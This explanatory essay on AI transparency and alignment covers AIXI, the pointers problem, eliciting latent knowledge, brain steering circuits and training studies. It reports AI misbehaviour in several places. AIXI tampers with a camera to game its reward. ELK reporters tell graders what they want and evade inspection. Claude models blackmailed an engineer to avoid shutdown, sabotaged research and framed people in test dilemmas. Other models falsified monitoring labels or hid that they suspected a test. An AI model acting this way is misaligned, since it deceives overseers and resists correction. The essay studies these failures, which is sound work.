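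The largest public effort is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up under Dalrymple in 2024. The plan was to develop languages for writing world-models and specifications, have AI systems help build the models and find the proofs, and test the result on problems such as running an electricity grid. By late 2025 the agency had shifted its emphasis from building its own AI to general tools for mathematical assurance. Those tools may be valuable for grids and software, where engineers already have good models, but a verified model of everything an AI might do in the world would have to cover far more.

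### Whether cheap code changes premise 2

Premise 2 is that people cannot write the necessary knowledge by hand, and much of the evidence for it concerns how much human labour this would take. AI has greatly reduced the labour needed to write software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude completed the move in 11 days.

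That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. If writing a rule about the world took no more effort than writing a line of code, one such project could match Cyc's number of rules in about 20 months, whereas Cyc took 2,000 person-years. A billion rules would take one project 56 years, or a hundred projects working in parallel about seven months. The effort of typing out the rules is therefore largely no longer an obstacle.

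Translating a program into another language is a special case, however, because the old version already defines what the new one should do. If the two behave differently, engineers know something is wrong, and they can find many of the differences automatically by running the same tests on both. Nobody has an old version of the world's common sense to copy. An AI asked to write a million rules about tires would have to get them from its own weights, from documents or from experiments, and somebody would have to find out which were false.

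Small errors add up when a system reasons with such rules. If each rule is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on 20 of them is right only about 82% of the time. Testing helps most where a computer can compare a rule's predictions with data, as in a video game, and least with customs, judgement and rare events.

Even so, some researchers think it is time to try explicit knowledge again. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* reports on a workshop where more than 50 of them considered what should follow Cyc. One idea was an open framework in which contributors would follow shared conventions to develop knowledge modules for practical applications. Language models could do much of the clerical work that Cyc's staff did by hand. Such modules would probably be useful and readable in well-defined fields.

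The argument about opacity depends less on who writes the rules than on where the knowledge comes from. When Claude writes a rule about tires from memory, a neural network has already learned it from data, even though the final product is a readable list. The list can contain only what the network can put into words or code, which may leave out much of what it has learned about how a tire looks. But people can inspect whatever the list does contain, and the finished program can run without the network that wrote it.

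## Which parts of a system must be transparent for it to be safe

People may never be able to read most of what a capable AI knows, but they may not need to. One reader of Byrnes's 2025 post suggested thinking of an AI as a world-model, which predicts the world, and another part that holds its values. The reader thought most people would accept an unreadable world-model if they were confident that the values were right. An AI much more intelligent than people will understand things they don't, so they won't be able to understand all of its world-model, but its values could be very simple.

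### A readable goal

The cleanest example of this division is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI predicts in Solomonoff's way, by giving a weight to every computable process that might be producing its observations. It then follows the plan $\pi$ with the highest expected reward over the next $m$ steps:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \mathbf{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m\,]$$

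Here $w_\nu$ is the current weight of process $\nu$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. All of AIXI's knowledge is in the weights, which nobody could read because there are infinitely many. Its goal is the short sum in brackets, which a programmer could replace without changing the weights. The same reader hoped that researchers would find a similar division inside trained networks and swap the learned values for ones that people can understand.

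However, AIXI's rewards are just numbers it receives, like sensor readings. Suppose its makers want it to guard a diamond, and they give it 1 point for each day that a camera shows the diamond in its vault. If guarding works 99% of the time, AIXI earns 0.99 points a day on average. Taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens always earns 1 point a day, so AIXI would do that instead. Anyone can read AIXI's goal of maximizing points, but it isn't the goal its makers had in mind.

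It would be better to reward the presence of the diamond than the picture, but each process that AIXI considers is an arbitrary program with no variable called "diamond".

### The pointers problem

Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that this difficulty affects almost everything people care about. People value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, not the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. If $x$ is what a person observes and $z$ stands for the latent variables in that person's model of the world, the person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

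$$\mathbf{E}\,[\,u(z) \mid x, a\,]$$

The function $u$ may be simple, but its inputs are defined only inside the person's world-model. To help the person, an AI has to find out what those inputs correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth thinks this, rather than the values themselves, is the conceptually hard part.

People sometimes care about things that don't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but no state of the world would satisfy that wish. People also care about strangers they will never meet and whose happiness they never affect. An AI could watch such a person for a lifetime without learning that they care about those strangers.

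Asking people doesn't solve the problem either. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, people will rank that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If the pictures include news reports of mass graves, people will rank that world low, and the AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news. People could rank the AI's possible actions instead, but they can't foresee where complicated actions will lead.

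The AI must therefore either adopt the person's world-model, in which case it will make the person's mistakes, or use a better model, in which $u$ may have no inputs. This is how an opaque world-model makes a system's goals opaque too. Even if people can read the line of code that sets a system to maximise human happiness, they can't tell what the system will pursue unless they know which internal quantity the code refers to.

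Wentworth thinks some such pointers may be possible. Even an alien would probably notice trees, because examining one tree helps to predict others. If his natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many human concepts have counterparts in an AI's world-model, but somebody still has to find them.

### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case much like the one above, in which an AI operates a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The AI then searches for actions that lead to videos people like. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

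Suppose an engineer wants to give this system the goal "the diamond is still in the vault". The predictor might have a node for the contents of each point in space rather than one for the diamond's location, so the engineer would have to write a calculation that checks every point inside the vault. In a less intuitive model, the diamond might be in the vault whenever node 38 equals node 187. The engineer could then write the goal in one line of code, but only if they knew what the nodes meant.

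The engineer could try to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question. People would supply the right answers in cases they were sure about, and hope that the reporter also answered correctly in the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training: a direct translator, which works out where the diamond is according to the predictor's model, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

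| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief tampers clumsily with the camera | Obvious fake picture | No | No |
| A thief tampers undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include cases like the last row, because people would label them wrongly. If people included such cases by mistake, the human simulator would score better, since it would copy their errors. A few labelled pictures were enough to find brightness in the network that drew tires, but labels don't help here because "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" get the same label in every case that people can judge.

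Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and tried to break each one they thought of. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would catch a reporter that copied the onlookers. But the training could still produce a reporter that checks for every trick a person might think of and misses tricks that rely on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but learning by gradient descent may take much less computation than producing explanations. For example, a future network that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way.

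Another idea was to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, of size $H$, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, of size $T$. The penalty favours the translator as long as $T < H$. But $H$ stays the same as the predictor grows, while $T$ may increase without any obvious limit, so the method might fail for the most capable systems. Penalising computing time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse computations the predictor has already done.

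Nobody knew how to rule out that a real network would learn to simulate people, but none of this shows that one would. Christiano and colleagues were asking for much less than full transparency. If the reporter truthfully answered that the camera was not showing what was in the room, people could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked or anything else about the AI. On this view, people need to read a few concepts very reliably, and the rest of the world-model can stay opaque.

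### What feedback cannot settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a version of this worry. They call an answer $y$ honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own beliefs:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y \mid x) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{A}(Y = y' \mid x) \quad \text{for every other answer } y'$$

Friedl and colleagues showed that an AI may learn to simulate the people or programs that grade it, instead of being honest, even if they make no mistakes during training. This can happen if the graders would make a mistake in some situation outside training and the training method has no preference among equally capable AIs. If the graders make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible score is dishonest.

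The first result shows only that dishonesty may happen. Real training methods are more likely to produce some networks than others that perform equally well, and this bias might favour honesty, although nobody has shown that it does. The theorem also assumes that the AI and its makers divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover the pointers problem. Even an AI with a perfect counterpart for every human concept could learn to say what its graders want to hear.

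The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so one way to avoid it is to use methods that look inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback. Their result is therefore an argument for some transparency, though it doesn't show how much is enough.

### How a brain might steer what it cannot read

Evolution seems to have faced the same difficulty. Alex Turner pointed out in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that a person's concept of death forms during life, in neurons that the genome can't identify in advance. So the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid, just as engineers can't say before training where a network will store "tree". Even if concepts usually form in predictable places, people blind from birth use their brains quite differently from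 sighted people. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they still care about other people.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes hypothesizes that over 90% of the human brain by volume starts out useless and becomes useful only by learning. This part includes the cortex and striatum (together about 80% of the brain) and the cerebellum (about 10%). The genome still supplies its learning algorithms and large-scale wiring. The rest of the brain, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. Byrnes calls it the steering subsystem because it sends rewards and other training signals to the parts that learn.

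The steering subsystem can't access what the cortex has learned, so it needs its own sensory processing. *Two subsystems*, another post in Byrnes's series, gives the example of a circuit in the mouse's brainstem that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. The genome couldn't have wired this reaction to the visual cortex instead, because learning determines which neurons there represent birds, if any do.

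Crude detectors don't explain why people also get nervous when somebody tells them that there is a spider behind them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brain contains small predictors that learn to anticipate the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the cortex. In the simplest version, a predictor adds up the activity $z_i$ of many patterns and adjusts its weights after each error:

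$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - \hat y)\,z_i$$

Here $y$ is 1 when the brainstem's spider detector fires. Suppose one pattern in the cortex represents spiders, its weight starts at 0, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Seeing three spiders raises the weight to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After that, just thinking of a spider produces most of the alarm. This learning is much like fitting the probes that researchers used on AlphaZero, except that an innate detector provides the labels.

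The method depends on accurate, well-timed labels. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the predictor could learn to trigger fear at the thought of Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem avoids this by forcing attention onto the spider first. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13* points out that the predictors also have to keep up as the cortex learns and its representations change. An AI that learned quickly would have the same problem, perhaps more severely.

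Byrnes considers the detectors and predictors rock-solid, but regards the explanation of particular social instincts, such as compassion, as much more speculative.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes is not sure whether the learning-from-scratch hypothesis is mainstream, because few neuroscientists discuss it directly. Byrnes thinks computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably agree with most of it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also describes a steering subsystem that trains the rest of the brain with many intermediate rewards, such as those for play and exploration. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would probably disagree strongly with the hypothesis, because they think the cortex contains specialised innate modules. Other researchers compare the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained.

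Newborns should provide a test of the hypothesis, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a clear innate behaviour would count against the hypothesis only if the cortex produced it, and the brainstem might produce it instead. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth.

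Byrnes also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome is probably too small to specify each connection, so the fine-scale wiring is likely random, and any circuit that uses the output has to learn what it means. This is suggestive, but weaker as evidence about the cortex.

Some critics accept that the brain learns its concepts but think the genome can still find them. A commenter on Turner's post argued that an innate circuit only has to match the right learned concept better than it matches any other, and only at one early stage, after which the learned concept can take over. Imprinting in birds seems to work this way, which would explain why newly hatched goslings follow a person if that is the first large moving thing they see. Another commenter suggested that evolution attached goals to much older systems for regulating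 the body, such as hunger. Turner gave about a 3% chance that the genome can directly detect several of the more interesting kinds of thought.

If Byrnes is roughly right, the innate part is small. One guess, in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, is that describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. People could read a few thousand lines, but they still wouldn't know what a particular adult wanted, because adult goals also depend on what the person has learned. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception. Byrnes also writes in *Two subsystems* that nobody knows how to build an innate drive to do what a supervisor wants.

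Byrnes doubts that interpretability tools alone could close this gap. A brain-like AI would keep learning as it ran, so its makers would have to keep pausing it to re-examine its concepts. A less careful company running 100,000 copies at full speed would overtake them.

### Elegant algorithms can still be dangerous

People could also make the learning algorithm transparent. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth argues that this would not be enough. An elegant algorithm is safe only if what it optimises is safe, and a messy algorithm that optimised the same thing might be about as safe. A simple algorithm also doesn't necessarily make it easier to work out what a system will end up optimising. Engineers know exactly what a language model's training rewards, but the trained model may contain processes that optimise for something else. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms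 for intelligence would have the same problem.

A commenter replied that a well-understood design can at least rule out particular failures, such as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates a decision. Suppose a stranger asks an AI for £10 and promises to return £$10^{20}$. If the AI assigns the promise a probability of 1 in $10^{15}$, the offer has an expected value of £100,000, so the AI pays. If its designers guarantee that it never assigns a probability above $1/N$ to a payoff of £$N$, no such offer has an expected value above £1, so the AI refuses.

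The commenter added that a safe system must avoid every serious failure, and that understanding one often means only that "you know how the AI will kill you". Wyeth also expects deeper understanding to help, partly because designers could choose the target more wisely. These benefits depend on knowing which failures to prevent.

### Training behaviour directly

People trust pilots and surgeons because of their training, examinations, track records and the threat of punishment, without inspecting their brains. Perhaps the same could work for AI. But most people also share roughly the same innate drives. Byrnes notes that some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts, so intelligence doesn't guarantee them. An AI would not have these instincts unless its makers worked out how to build them in, so training would have to do more to make an AI trustworthy than it does for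 a surgeon.

There is some evidence that it can. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why earlier Claude models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI about to be shut down finds emails revealing that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of example responses and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

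| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because its examples look little like the test. In them, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why). In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution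 and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

So developers can improve behaviour in new situations without knowing where a network stores its values. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that a good test score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas similar to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. They warn that such training can make problems harder to detect without removing them. They don't fully understand why their better methods work, and they say their tests can't rule out catastrophic actions by Opus 4.5, even though it never misbehaved on this set of tests.

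Later evidence supports that caution. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

### Why passing tests is not enough

Tests sample a system's behaviour, and statistics limits what a sample can show. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each occasion, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

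$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity suggested that it sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well in real use.

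An explanation of how a model works can cover cases nobody has tested. Researchers who read the bracket-counting circuit in a small sparse network correctly predicted that it would make mistakes on long lists. But a partial explanation may omit the mechanism that matters, and a tool trained on human judgements could learn to report what looks true to people, as the human simulator does. Developers therefore need evidence from both explanations and behavioural tests, and evidence from tests is still much easier to get.

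In the vault, years of tests that included no undetectable theft would not show whether the reporter was a direct translator or a human simulator. Knowing which of the predictor's nodes the reporter used would help. A simple human simulator reads only the nodes for the actions and the video, which engineers can locate without understanding the rest of the network. But Christiano and colleagues found that a reporter could evade this check too. It could detect early in the calculation that a thief had disabled the camera, infer that no person would ever see the theft, and answer that the diamond was safe before the predictor had computed what the video would show.
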